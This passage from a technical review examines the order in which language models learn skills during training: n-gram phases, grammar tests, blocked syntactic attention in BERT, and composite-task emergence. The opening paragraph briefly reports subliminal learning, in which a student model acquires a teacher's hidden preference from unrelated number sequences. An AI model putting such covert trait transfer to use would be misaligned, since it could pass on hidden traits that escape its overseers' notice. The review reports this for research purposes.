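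That test was subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference, such as a liking for bears, from a teacher's outputs that never mention it. The student learned from number sequences written by the teacher. When student and teacher came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs. This fell to 47% when they shared only starting weights, 16% when they shared only data order and 19% when they shared neither. In Pythia, then, starting weights seem to affect the finished network more than data order does. In a second family of models, OLMo, the result was 37% when student and teacher shared starting weights but were trained on different text collections, the same as when they shared neither.

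The same experiments include one real comparison of when abilities appear. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different checkpoints, this time training the student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Teachers could pass on a preference by step 2,000, but students could not pick one up until some point between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This order held in all 33 sets of pairings, which included models with different starting weights, data orders and training text. The order was less consistent with number sequences. Transfer rose sharply only much later in training, at different times in different models, and some checkpoints were better teachers than students while others were better students than teachers.

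## Language models: word statistics and grammar

A model's predictions are better evidence of what it has learned than the training maps of the Pythia runs, which describe its weights. Researchers have compared language models' predictions with simple word statistics and have tested the models on grammar. In both cases, different models learn in broadly similar orders. In one experiment, researchers also blocked a step in how a model learns grammar to test whether later steps depend on it.

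### Predicting from short phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in some text. In the ten-word text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", "cat" occurs twice, so a 1-gram model, which ignores context, gives it a probability of 2/10. A 2-gram model uses one previous word. "The" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so after "the" the model gives "cat" a probability of 2/3. A 3-gram model uses two previous words. Only "mat" follows "on the", so after those two words the model gives "mat" a probability of 1.

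Long n-grams often have no count at all. A simple remedy is to fall back on a shorter one at a discount:

p(w | context) = c(context, w) / c(context) if the text contains the whole sequence, and otherwise 0.4 × p(w | context without its first word),

where c is the number of occurrences. "Cat" never follows "on the" in the example, so its estimate there is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used this formula to compare language models with n-grams of one to five words, counted in the text that each model had trained on. They examined 1,418 model instances, which are checkpoints from 81 training runs:

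| Models | Architecture | Weights | Runs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 55 | The Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | 8 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

OpenWebText is a collection of web pages. Mamba and RWKV read text in order and carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The researchers trained the three Parc groups themselves, using the same six seeds for each architecture. Models with the same seed read the same sequences at the same steps, whatever their architecture. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text.

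The test items were about 78,000 words, each in a sentence that neither training text contained. At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues correlated the model's log probabilities for these words with those from n-grams of each length. In every group, the correlations peaked in order of length, starting with single-word frequencies. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) had found the same order in five seeds of one GPT-2 model. Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer also learned token pairs before longer sequences.

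From step 80 of 4,000, the predictions of the eighteen Parc models correlated at 0.93 or more, both across seeds and across architectures. Word frequency could account for much of the early agreement, because two models that each correlate with it at 0.97 must correlate with each other at about 0.88 or more, even if they have nothing else in common. But the agreement lasted until the end of training, when frequency explained much less.

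### Size, text and one odd checkpoint

The n-gram statistics overlap, because a word that is common overall is also common after many particular phrases. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicted each model's output from word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar in meaning the word was to its context. The weight on frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally both changed more slowly. The three predictors explained 86–98% of the variation when frequency mattered most, and at least half afterward. For the largest models, up to half of the variation late in training comes from something else, so the phases describe early learning much better than late learning.

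Model size changed the timing and extent of the phases but not their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 sizes entered them later. Larger models' predictions also moved further from single-word frequencies, perhaps because smaller models lack the capacity to replace these frequencies with anything better.

The order was also the same for both training texts. The models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though they read about 0.5 million tokens per step compared with 2 million. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the two groups also differed in batch size and other settings.

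The exception was the checkpoint at step 256,000 of the 345-million-weight GPT-2 with seed 49, whose correlations with the n-grams were inconsistent with those of the other seeds. The phases had appeared long before, so this doesn't change the order in which they first appeared. Michaelov and colleagues also left out seed 21 because the larger model trained from it had a known problem. As with Pythia, where two runs failed, the consistent order was therefore found among runs that trained normally.

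### Why short phrases come first

The simplest explanation is that longer phrases are rarer. Suppose a word pair occurs once in 10,000 words and a five-word phrase once in 100 million. In a million words of training text, the pair will appear about 100 times and the phrase almost certainly won't appear at all. Even a program that only counted word sequences would reliably estimate the frequencies of pairs long before those of five-word phrases.

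A neural network can generalise from similar phrases, so it doesn't need to see each one many times. But it still needs enough text to detect that distant words are related. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed for an artificial grammar that the amount of training text limits how far apart words can be for a model to use the relation between them. They conjectured that the same holds for real language.

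Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this into a formula. The strongest correlation between two tokens n places apart shrinks roughly as n^(−β), where β depends on the text. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is around P^(−1/2). The correlation stands out from the noise once it is the larger of the two, which requires

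P > n^(2β), up to a constant.

If β were 1, for example, a model would need four times as much text to use words twice as far back. The researchers tested the formula by training separate transformers on different amounts of children's stories and Wikipedia articles. They plotted the loss against the amount of text for each context length n. When they divided the amount of text by n^(2β) and rescaled the loss accordingly, the curves for different context lengths roughly overlapped.

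So the data alone could produce the order, but they can't fully determine the timing. Pythia models of different sizes entered the phases at different steps, even though they were trained on the same amount of text per step. Cagnetta and colleagues also assume that a network quickly learns to use a context length once the data allow it, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

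Training can favour short contexts even when data are plentiful. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that has to estimate n-grams from its input instead of storing them in its weights. It proves that the gradient is almost zero at solutions that use a shorter context than the task requires, so these solutions could produce stages as saddle points do in deep linear networks. The theorem concerns the average loss over all possible sequences, so a shortage of text can't explain these points. But it doesn't prove that training visits them in order.

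Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system trained to predict the next word may have to go through n-grams of increasing length. Their evidence comes from English text, however, and it is easy to invent text for which this would fail. One example is a stream of digits in groups of three, where the first two are random zeros and ones, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. One previous digit never helps to predict the next, but two sometimes do, so a network trained on this stream would have no pair statistics to learn and no 2-gram stage.

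### The order of grammar skills

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) asked whether models also learn grammar in the same order. They used BLiMP, which Elgaar and Amiri later used on Pythia. It has 67 tests, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. At each checkpoint, they recorded a model's accuracy on every test, then correlated the 67 accuracies with another model's.

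Four small GPT-2 models with different seeds correlated very highly by step 10,000, when they still predicted text poorly, and the correlation stayed very high. Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues compared a 4-layer and a 12-layer GPT-2 at points where they predicted text equally well, and found a correlation above 0.9. The models also tended to get the same sentence pairs right, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. A comparison with Transformer-XL, which is designed for longer contexts, showed little effect of architecture, but that model never reached the later part of the order.

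Three more small models were each trained on web pages, film subtitles or news. Changing the training text affected the correlations more than changing the seed did, but this effect shrank as training continued. Correlations with finished models from other research groups were lower, at 0.6 to 0.8.

Two networks were generally most alike when their average accuracies were equal, so a network's average accuracy was a good guide to which tests it could pass. But a network and a 5-gram model with the same average accuracy could have quite different strengths, so the difficulty of the tests alone doesn't explain the order in which networks learn to pass them.

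As with the Pythia probes, correlations can be high even when models learn some tests in reverse order. Here, this is because scores on some BLiMP tests are nearly perfect from the start and scores on others stay near zero in every model.

Many of the early changes in accuracy also have little to do with grammar. Choshen and colleagues found that word frequency alone gives perfect answers on 7 of the 67 tests and fails completely on 8. In one test, a model can get every pair right by always preferring "she" to "herself". Their networks did well on some of these tests at first, then got worse as they relied less on simple word statistics. The networks' scores first resembled those of models that ignore word order, and later resembled those of n-gram models, which use word order. In both kinds of study, the networks start with crude statistics and come to depend on more of the context.

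If a skill improves, declines and recovers, its emergence time depends on which rise the researcher counts. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, found such U-shaped curves on individual grammar tests in Llama and Pythia models, along with S-shaped and erratic ones. Averaging over all the tests gives a much smoother curve that hides these shapes.

### One after another or all at once

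A shared order of learning can arise in two ways. In sequential learning, a model starts learning a harder skill only after it has mastered an easier one. In parallel learning, all the skills start improving at the same time but at different speeds. A single accuracy threshold can't distinguish the two, because skills can cross it in the same order either way.

In *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on Wikipedia articles and tested them on 96 language skills every 100 steps. All the models ended above chance on 64 of these skills. The researchers ordered the skills by the step at which each model reached 90% of its final accuracy. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.743.

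This rank correlation is well above chance but far below what an invariant sequence would give. Sixty-four skills make 2,016 pairs, and a correlation of this size usually means that two models learn roughly 450 of those pairs in opposite orders. Some of these reversals will be measurement error, since the accuracy curves were noisy and a skill with low final accuracy can cross its 90% mark by luck.

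Evanson and colleagues concluded that language models learn skills in parallel. They divided the 64 skills into early, middle and late groups, and scores on 95% of the tests in each group had begun to improve within the first 300 training steps.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found sequential learning in three GPT-2 runs. They compared the model's predictions after two related phrases, rather than measuring accuracy. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. For example, a noun phrase often follows "the storm surprised" but rarely "the storm vanished", so a model that has learned the difference should predict different next words.

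The three runs developed these distinctions in the same order:

- Before step 100, verbs that take an object and verbs that don't.
- After step 100, classes of verbs, such as those in "gave it to the" (usually a person) and "went to the" (usually a place).
- At around step 950, relative clauses with verbs such as "speak with".
- At around step 1,900, relative clauses with verbs such as "give to".

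Before each distinction emerged, its divergence was close to zero. Three runs would agree on the order of the first three items by luck one time in 36, so the order is probably real. The last two items show that the models did not learn relative clauses as a single skill.

The different measures could explain why the two studies disagree. Accuracy on a grammar test can rise as soon as a model learns which words are common, before it has learned any of the grammar. Evanson and colleagues found such a bias, towards plural verbs, at the start of training. The early improvement in all their groups may therefore partly reflect word statistics, and the models may learn the grammar itself later and in sequence. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same training runs.

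Within each distinction, the general pattern also came no later than the details. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 treated "give" and "go" differently about 50 steps before it began to distinguish verbs within the same class. They built a simple model that only counted which words occur with each verb in the same training text. This model learned the peculiarities of single verbs first, and distinguished the classes only after reading much more. Learning from this text therefore doesn't require starting with the classes.

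*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial languages. It covers six languages that arrange the same categories of words in different orders, with ten transformers trained on each. The transformers learned the most general patterns first, rather than starting with the smallest categories and merging them later. Early in training, they predicted sequences that fitted the general patterns but had never occurred in the data.

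### Do children learn in the same order?

Evanson and colleagues compared the models with children using recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months. The linguists who had studied these children grouped 11 kinds of sentence into three stages. Only three kinds had a good match among the tests for language models: simple sentences, questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses. The tests measured subject-verb agreement in each kind of sentence. If 55% accuracy counts as having learned a kind, 46 of the 48 models learned the three in the same order as the children.

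Evanson and colleagues calculate the chance of this as (1/6)⁴⁶, since three skills can be learned in six orders. This treats the models as independent, but they all had the same architecture and training text. If something about the text or the architecture leads nearly all of them to learn the skills in the same order, the chance that it is the children's order is 1 in 6, however many models are trained. Testing more skills would make the comparison stronger.

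The result also depends on the threshold. By the other criterion, 90% of final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last of the 64 skills the models learned. The models also passed the test on relative clauses without really mastering the grammar, because the nearby noun often has the same number as the subject. They did no better than chance when the two differed, as in "the keys that the man holds are old", where "man" is singular but the verb must be plural to agree with "keys".

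The children were also tested differently from the models. Researchers counted a structure as learned only if a child used it in a recording of about 150 utterances, so a child who understood relative clauses but didn't happen to use one would have failed. In both children and models, the order of learning may depend on how common the structures are, how complicated they are, or both.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), a follow-up study, gives little reason to think that the resemblance goes further. The order in which models learned words didn't improve predictions of the age at which children learn them, once the predictions accounted for word frequency, concreteness and word class. Models trained on the language individual children had heard predicted which words each child could say slightly better than chance, but word frequency alone did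 slightly better still.

Children and language models also differ in how much they learn from a given amount of language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites estimates that children process sentences much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words were still barely above chance at forming questions. If a model never learns a skill from the amount of language a child hears, we can't compare when the model and the child learn it.

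### Blocking a step

All these studies observed ordinary training, which can show that one skill comes before another but not whether the second needs the first. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested this by preventing a step in the development of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides.

As BERT trains, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, in "the dog near the gates barks", one head might link "barks" to "dog". Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by how often the best head for each relation picked out the correct word. In ordinary runs with three seeds, it rose abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy rose soon afterwards. Both changes occurred during a steep fall in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

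To block the first change, they added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the strongest attention that any head gives to the pair. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Treatment | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
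|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppression throughout training removed the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy and made the models worse at predicting words. Their BLiMP accuracy was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and the standard errors of 2 to 5 points leave the exact size of the deficit uncertain. Suppression mainly affected grammar, since the gap on GLUE, a set of broader language tasks for which the models received extra training, was 5 points at step 100,000 and 1 point at step 300,000.

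The suppressed models' loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues think that these models relied instead on the meaning of words further away, because their attention depended less on distance. When tested on short passages with one word missing, the models improved first on the longest and then on progressively shorter ones. This order resembles the n-gram phases in reverse, but the test measured how well BERT handles short passages, not how closely it matches n-gram frequencies.

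Lifting the penalty had very different effects depending on when it happened:

- At step 3,000, before the alternative strategy emerged, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. The models were slightly better at step 100,000, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.
- Around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was emerging, the models ended up worse on every measure than those released earlier or later.
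- After longer suppression, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention became later and weaker, and eventually did not occur at all. The damage to performance was nevertheless limited.

### A usual predecessor and a necessary one

A step that usually comes before another in training may not be necessary for it. In Singh and colleagues' character-labelling networks, in-context learning normally came before the final method, but the networks could also reach that method without it.

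The evidence that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is stronger. When Chen and colleagues changed when syntactic attention appeared, the rise in grammatical ability still came after it. Ordinary variation between runs would not have revealed this, because across 25 BERT models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. The two results are consistent if a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and all 25 had enough. This would also explain why encouraging syntactic attention did little to improve BLiMP accuracy.

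But the penalty may have blocked part of the skill itself. To make "barks" agree with "dog", a transformer has to move information from one word to the other, which it does through attention. It might therefore need syntactic attention every time it applies the grammar, not only to learn it. To test this, researchers could let a model learn the grammar normally, then suppress syntactic attention and continue training. If the grammar survived, the model would have needed syntactic attention only to learn it.

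The abrupt rise may not be strictly necessary, because the models released late from the penalty never had it and their performance suffered only limited damage. Some syntactic attention may have developed gradually once the penalty was gone, in which case grammar would depend on that attention but not on a distinct stage. There is no comparable evidence for the n-gram phases, because Michaelov and colleagues observed them without trying to prevent any. A model kept from matching word frequencies early in training might still learn longer phrases and grammar.

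## Ninety-one skills across model families and sizes

The experiments on grammar used a single kind of skill and mostly small models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested a much wider range of skills in models with up to 13 billion weights. They proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that language models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the composite ones built from them, even though nobody arranges the training text that way. Wu and colleagues had already used the phrase "implicit curricula" for the order in which image classifiers learn examples. The new hypothesis makes three predictions:

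- A skill emerges no later than any skill built from it.
- Different models acquire skills in similar orders.
- Skills that a model represents similarly inside itself have similar learning curves.

### The tasks and the models

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include handling strings of letters, forming plurals, translating words, recalling capitals, arithmetic, logic and questions about short passages. Some come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests for people. The composite tasks chain two or three operations.

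| Task | Kind | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Simple | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Gerund | Simple | run | running |
| Two-step arithmetic | Simple | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Gerund in capitals | Composite | run | RUNNING |
| Spanish to English, reversed | Composite | hola | olleh |
| English to French, in capitals, reversed | Composite | hello | RUOJNOB |

A task is "simple" here if it isn't built from others on the list, though some simple tasks are hard. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

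The study uses models whose developers released checkpoints: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights; OLMo-3 with 7 billion; Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion; and Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-weight models from the LLM360 project. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language, while Crystal was trained on much more code. The main results table also includes a tenth model, Pythia with 2.8 billion weights.

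Liu and colleagues followed each model for up to a trillion tokens (300 billion for Pythia). They report taking checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens, but also report about 20 checkpoints per model, which over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

This is a harder test than changing the seed, because the models differ in size, training text and training settings at once. That also means it can't show which of these differences causes a disagreement. There is only one run of each model, so the study can't compare differences between models with differences between seeds.

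### From copying to multistep reasoning

In the main analysis, a skill counts as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 80%. Copying and simple coreference, such as working out whom "she" refers to, came first. Changing the case of letters and finding facts in a passage also came early, followed by gerunds and plurals, then by tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last, if they emerged at all.

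The rank correlations between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, all far above chance, with a mean of 0.81 over the 45 pairs of the ten models. With 91 skills and no ties, a correlation of 0.81 would usually mean that two models learn about 800 of the 4,095 pairs of skills in opposite orders. That is far too many for a strict invariant sequence, though the broad order could still be the same.

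Averaging the published correlations by group shows that size matters more than family:

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10 | 0.82 |
| Different families | 35 | 0.81 |
| Both up to 1.4 billion weights | 3 | 0.88 |
| Both 7 billion or more | 15 | 0.88 |
| One from each size group | 18 | 0.75 |

The smallest OLMo-2 model, for example, has a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia but only 0.72 with the largest OLMo-2. The training text seems to matter less, since Amber and Crystal have a correlation of 0.87 even though they were trained on different mixtures.

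### Ties and skills that never emerge

All these correlations involve tied emergence times. With checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens, a skill that reaches 80% at 21 billion and another that reaches it at 39 billion both get an emergence time of 40 billion. The most information is lost in the earliest part of training. In the Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the probes for grammar and other properties improved most before step 10,000, which is about 21 billion tokens. Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart would miss nearly all of that period.

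Skills that never reach the threshold cause a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues give them all the same final rank, as if they had emerged just after training ended. Two models' rankings can then be highly correlated because the models fail at the same tasks, even if they learned the others in different orders.

Suppose two models both fail to learn the same 41 of the 91 skills and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders. The correlation would still average about 0.82, because every learned skill ranks ahead of every unlearned one in both lists. With 20 unlearned skills instead of 41, it would average about 0.52.

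Leaving out these skills would also lose information. If two models both learn copying and neither learns to reverse words, they share a real similarity, but it is in what they can do by the end of training rather than in the order they learned it. A correlation over only the skills that both models learned would test the order, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. The shared final rank may also explain part of the size effect, since two small models are likely to fail at many of the same tasks.

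### Fixed and relative thresholds

A threshold can be a fixed accuracy or a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. In this invented example, one model learns two tasks:

| Tokens seen | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 40 billion | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 60 billion | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 80 billion | 0.95 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, B emerges at 20 billion tokens and A at 40 billion. With a threshold of 0.8, A emerges at 60 billion and B never does, so A comes first. If the threshold is 80% of each task's best score, it is 0.76 for A and 0.48 for B. A then emerges at 60 billion and B at 20 billion, so B comes first again. Even requiring accuracy to exceed 0.5 instead of reach it changes the result, because both tasks then emerge at 40 billion.

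Liu and colleagues compared four definitions on nine models, or 36 pairs of models. These comparisons cover between 93 and 107 tasks, so the task set differs slightly from the one in the main analysis.

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
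| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Some pairs of models lose most of their agreement when the threshold is relative. The correlation between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia falls from 0.67 with the stable 80% threshold to 0.08 when the threshold is 80% of the best score.

Their explanation is that a relative threshold doesn't measure competence. A weak model whose best score on a task is 10% passes the threshold at 8%, perhaps very early, when it can't really do the task. A strong model has to score much higher before its skill counts as having emerged. (They write that the strong model might never reach the threshold, but every model reaches any fraction of its own best score at some point.) A fixed threshold would instead mark the point where the model's method for the task starts to work, and they suggest that models share the order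 in which this happens.

That is reasonable, and for some tasks 80% of a tiny best score is only noise. But the relative threshold also removes the shared final rank, since any model with a best score above zero eventually passes it. Some of the fall in agreement could therefore come from losing this shared rank, which raises agreement under the fixed thresholds. Applying both kinds of threshold only to skills that both models learn well would separate the two explanations.

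A fixed threshold has its own problem, which is that a model can pass a short test by guessing. Three of the six logic tests have only 12 questions, each with two possible answers. A model that guesses will get more than half right 39% of the time, so over several checkpoints it is likely to pass a 50% threshold without having learned any logic. This is much less of a problem at 80%, because a guessing model gets at least 10 right only about 2% of the time.

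### When the whole comes before its parts

Liu and colleagues found that a composite task sometimes emerges before one or both of its parts. In 54 of 76 cases the composite emerged no earlier than either part, in 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. These inversions seem impossible at first, because a model that turns "run" into "RUNNING" must have both formed the gerund and used capitals, so the composite task and its parts should form a measurement sequence.

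They don't say what the 76 cases are. Their method section says they count every combination of composite task, part and model, which would give several hundred. Seventy-six is twice 38, so the cases could be pairs that match each composite task with each of its two parts, but a single pair couldn't be classed as "before both" because that result involves both parts. They may instead have counted each composite task twice, for example in two conditions. The proportions are therefore hard to interpret as a rate per model.

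If a composite task and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last, between its parts, or first a third of the time each. The actual shares were 71%, 25% and 4%, so composites strongly tended to come late. But the rule counts a tie as a success, and a composite task that never emerges can't violate it. Of the 38 composite tasks, 14 involve reversing a word, and these usually scored zero throughout training.

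Some of the delay is also arithmetic. If a model makes independent mistakes in the two steps, its accuracy on the composite is the product of its accuracies on the parts. Two parts at 85% give a composite at 72%, below the 80% threshold for emergence. Both parts have to reach nearly 90% before the composite reaches 80%. So the composite would emerge later even if the model could combine the two operations as soon as it learned them.

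A model can pass a composite test before the simpler ones because Liu and colleagues tested each skill with separate questions. The order would be guaranteed only if the same answers were used to score everything. For example, if "RUNNING" were scored once as a correct gerund, ignoring the capitals, and again for being in capitals, no model could pass the composite test before passing both simple ones. With separate questions, an inversion means that the composite test did not require the ability that the simple test measured. This can happen in several ways.

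The inputs may differ between the simple and composite tests. All three strong inversions involve giving the first letter. In the example for the simple version, the input is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t". The composite versions use single words, such as "AFGHANISTAN", which has to become "a". A model might well be able to give the first letter of a word but fail when the input is a sentence. Similarly, the simple tests of upper and lower case use single letters, while the composites use words.

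The same exact-match rule may understate a model's ability on simple tasks more than on composite ones. A model that answers a simple question correctly but adds a full stop or an extra word may fail the match. It may do better on the composite task if the examples in that prompt make the required format clearer. Liu and colleagues don't report the models' wrong answers, so we can't tell how often this happened.

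Models may also solve some composite tasks by a shortcut. One task is to translate an English word into Spanish and give the first letter. The example in the task list is "hello", with the answer "h", for "hola", but a model that skipped the translation and gave the first letter of "hello" would also be right. Another task is to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result. This is the first letter of the original word, so a model that can't reverse anything can do the task perfectly. Scandura's objection to Brainerd applies here too, since the task doesn't determine the method.

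The inversions are therefore poor evidence that a model can combine operations it doesn't have. But the 54 cases in the expected order are also weaker evidence for a developmental sequence than they seem, because shared difficulty, the product rule and failure to emerge can all put a composite task late in the order.

### Learning curves and internal representations

For the third prediction, Liu and colleagues gave a model examples of a task and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They averaged this activity over the prompts the model answered correctly to get a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task inside the model. They then predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

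Across the nine models, the predicted curves explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in the actual curves and were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. When the predictions used only simple tasks, the average error was about 13 points higher. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from other composite tasks, some of which are very similar to the one being predicted. For instance, translating from French and answering in capitals differs from another composite task only in letter case.

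Explained variation can also overstate how accurate the predictions are, because it is a squared correlation and ignores how far one rising curve lies above another. For the smallest Pythia, restricting the prediction to simple tasks raised explained variation from 68% to 72% but also increased the average error from 20 points to 30. Since the vectors come from correct answers, the method can't predict a skill that the model has never shown.

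### The same tasks after a different start

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused these tasks on four of their own models, each with 254 million weights. One started from random weights. The other three had first trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of artificial data: steps of formal logic, bracket-like formal languages, or simple algorithms such as sorting. All four then trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

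The model warmed up on logic reached an average accuracy of 80% on the selected tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with a random start. The order changed less than the pace. The correlations between the random-start model and the other three were 0.77 to 0.80. Between the warmed-up models, they ranged from 0.56 for formal languages and logic to 0.90 for algorithms and logic.

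Each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and apparently only those that both models learned, which would remove the problem of the shared final rank. The correlations are therefore some evidence that the order among learned skills is also similar, but they are very imprecise with so few tasks. A correlation of 0.56 over 15 tasks is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues also had only one full run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

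Their selection of tasks fits the explanation of the inversions above. They kept the tasks on which at least one of the three warmed-up models reached 80%. The 17 that qualified include putting a word in lower case and giving its first letter, and giving the last letter of a reversed word, but not the simple first-letter or reversal tasks. So at least one model passed each of these composite tests, while apparently none of the three passed either simple one. It would be more accurate to say that the composite tests didn't need the simpler stage than to say, in Piaget's terms, that the models skipped it.

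### Broad groups hold and close pairs swap

It is hard to know how often a model trained on natural text practises each skill. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight artificial tasks in equal proportions. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

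The table shows when this happened for five of the tasks at medium difficulty. The other three (copying, reversing and comparing two numbers) took at most 700 steps at every size.

| Weights | Parity | Sorting | Addition | Modular arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 5,700 | 6,500 | 6,900 |
| 1.8 million | 900 | 900 | 3,100 | 5,100 | 5,400 |
| 7.4 million | 3,700 | 900 | 3,900 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
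| 25.2 million | 2,500 | 700 | 3,200 | 3,600 | 4,100 |
| 85 million | 600 | 900 | 3,500 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| 151 million | 900 | 500 | 2,600 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

At every size, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication came after all the other tasks. The order within each group is less stable. Parity came before sorting at two sizes and after it at three, and the order of modular arithmetic and multiplication also varied. One would expect this if a partial order fixed only the pairs of tasks with very different difficulty. However, Billa used these same times to sort the tasks into easy and hard, so the agreement at all six sizes doesn't confirm a grouping stated in advance.

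Billa's models learned to reverse a string about as early as to copy one, whereas in Liu and colleagues' models most tasks that involved reversal never emerged. This is probably because Billa's models receive text one character at a time. An ordinary language model receives a common word as one or two tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters it has to reverse. The way the data are divided up can therefore affect how difficult a skill is and where it falls in the order.

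The choice of measure also mattered here. The models' log probability for the correct answers passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. At that earlier point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%.

### Replaying a small model's order in a large one

If small and large models learn in similar orders, training a small model might show how to train a large one. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*. They further trained existing models on five skills at once and tried to reach a target for each skill with as little training as possible.

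Their program, LogFloor, checks the model after each round of training. The score for skill k is

s_k = (loss at the start) / (loss now),

so a score of 3 means that the loss has fallen to a third. If the target is τ_k, the shortfall is d_k = τ_k − s_k, or zero once the model has reached the target. Before some smoothing and limits, the share of the next round's data that goes to skill k is proportional to

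q_k · exp(d_k / η),

where q_k is a fixed base share and η sets how strongly the program favours the skill that is furthest behind. With two skills, equal base shares, a target of 3 for both and η at 0.5, scores of 2.0 and 2.8 would give the weaker skill about 83% of the data.

Choi and colleagues ran LogFloor on a Pythia model with 70 million weights, recorded these shares in each round, and replayed the record in a Pythia model with 12 billion. They first trained the large model for three rounds on equal shares, because the two models progress at different speeds. They then compared its scores with those of a small model trained in the same way, found the point where the scores were most similar, and replayed the record from there without further adjustment.

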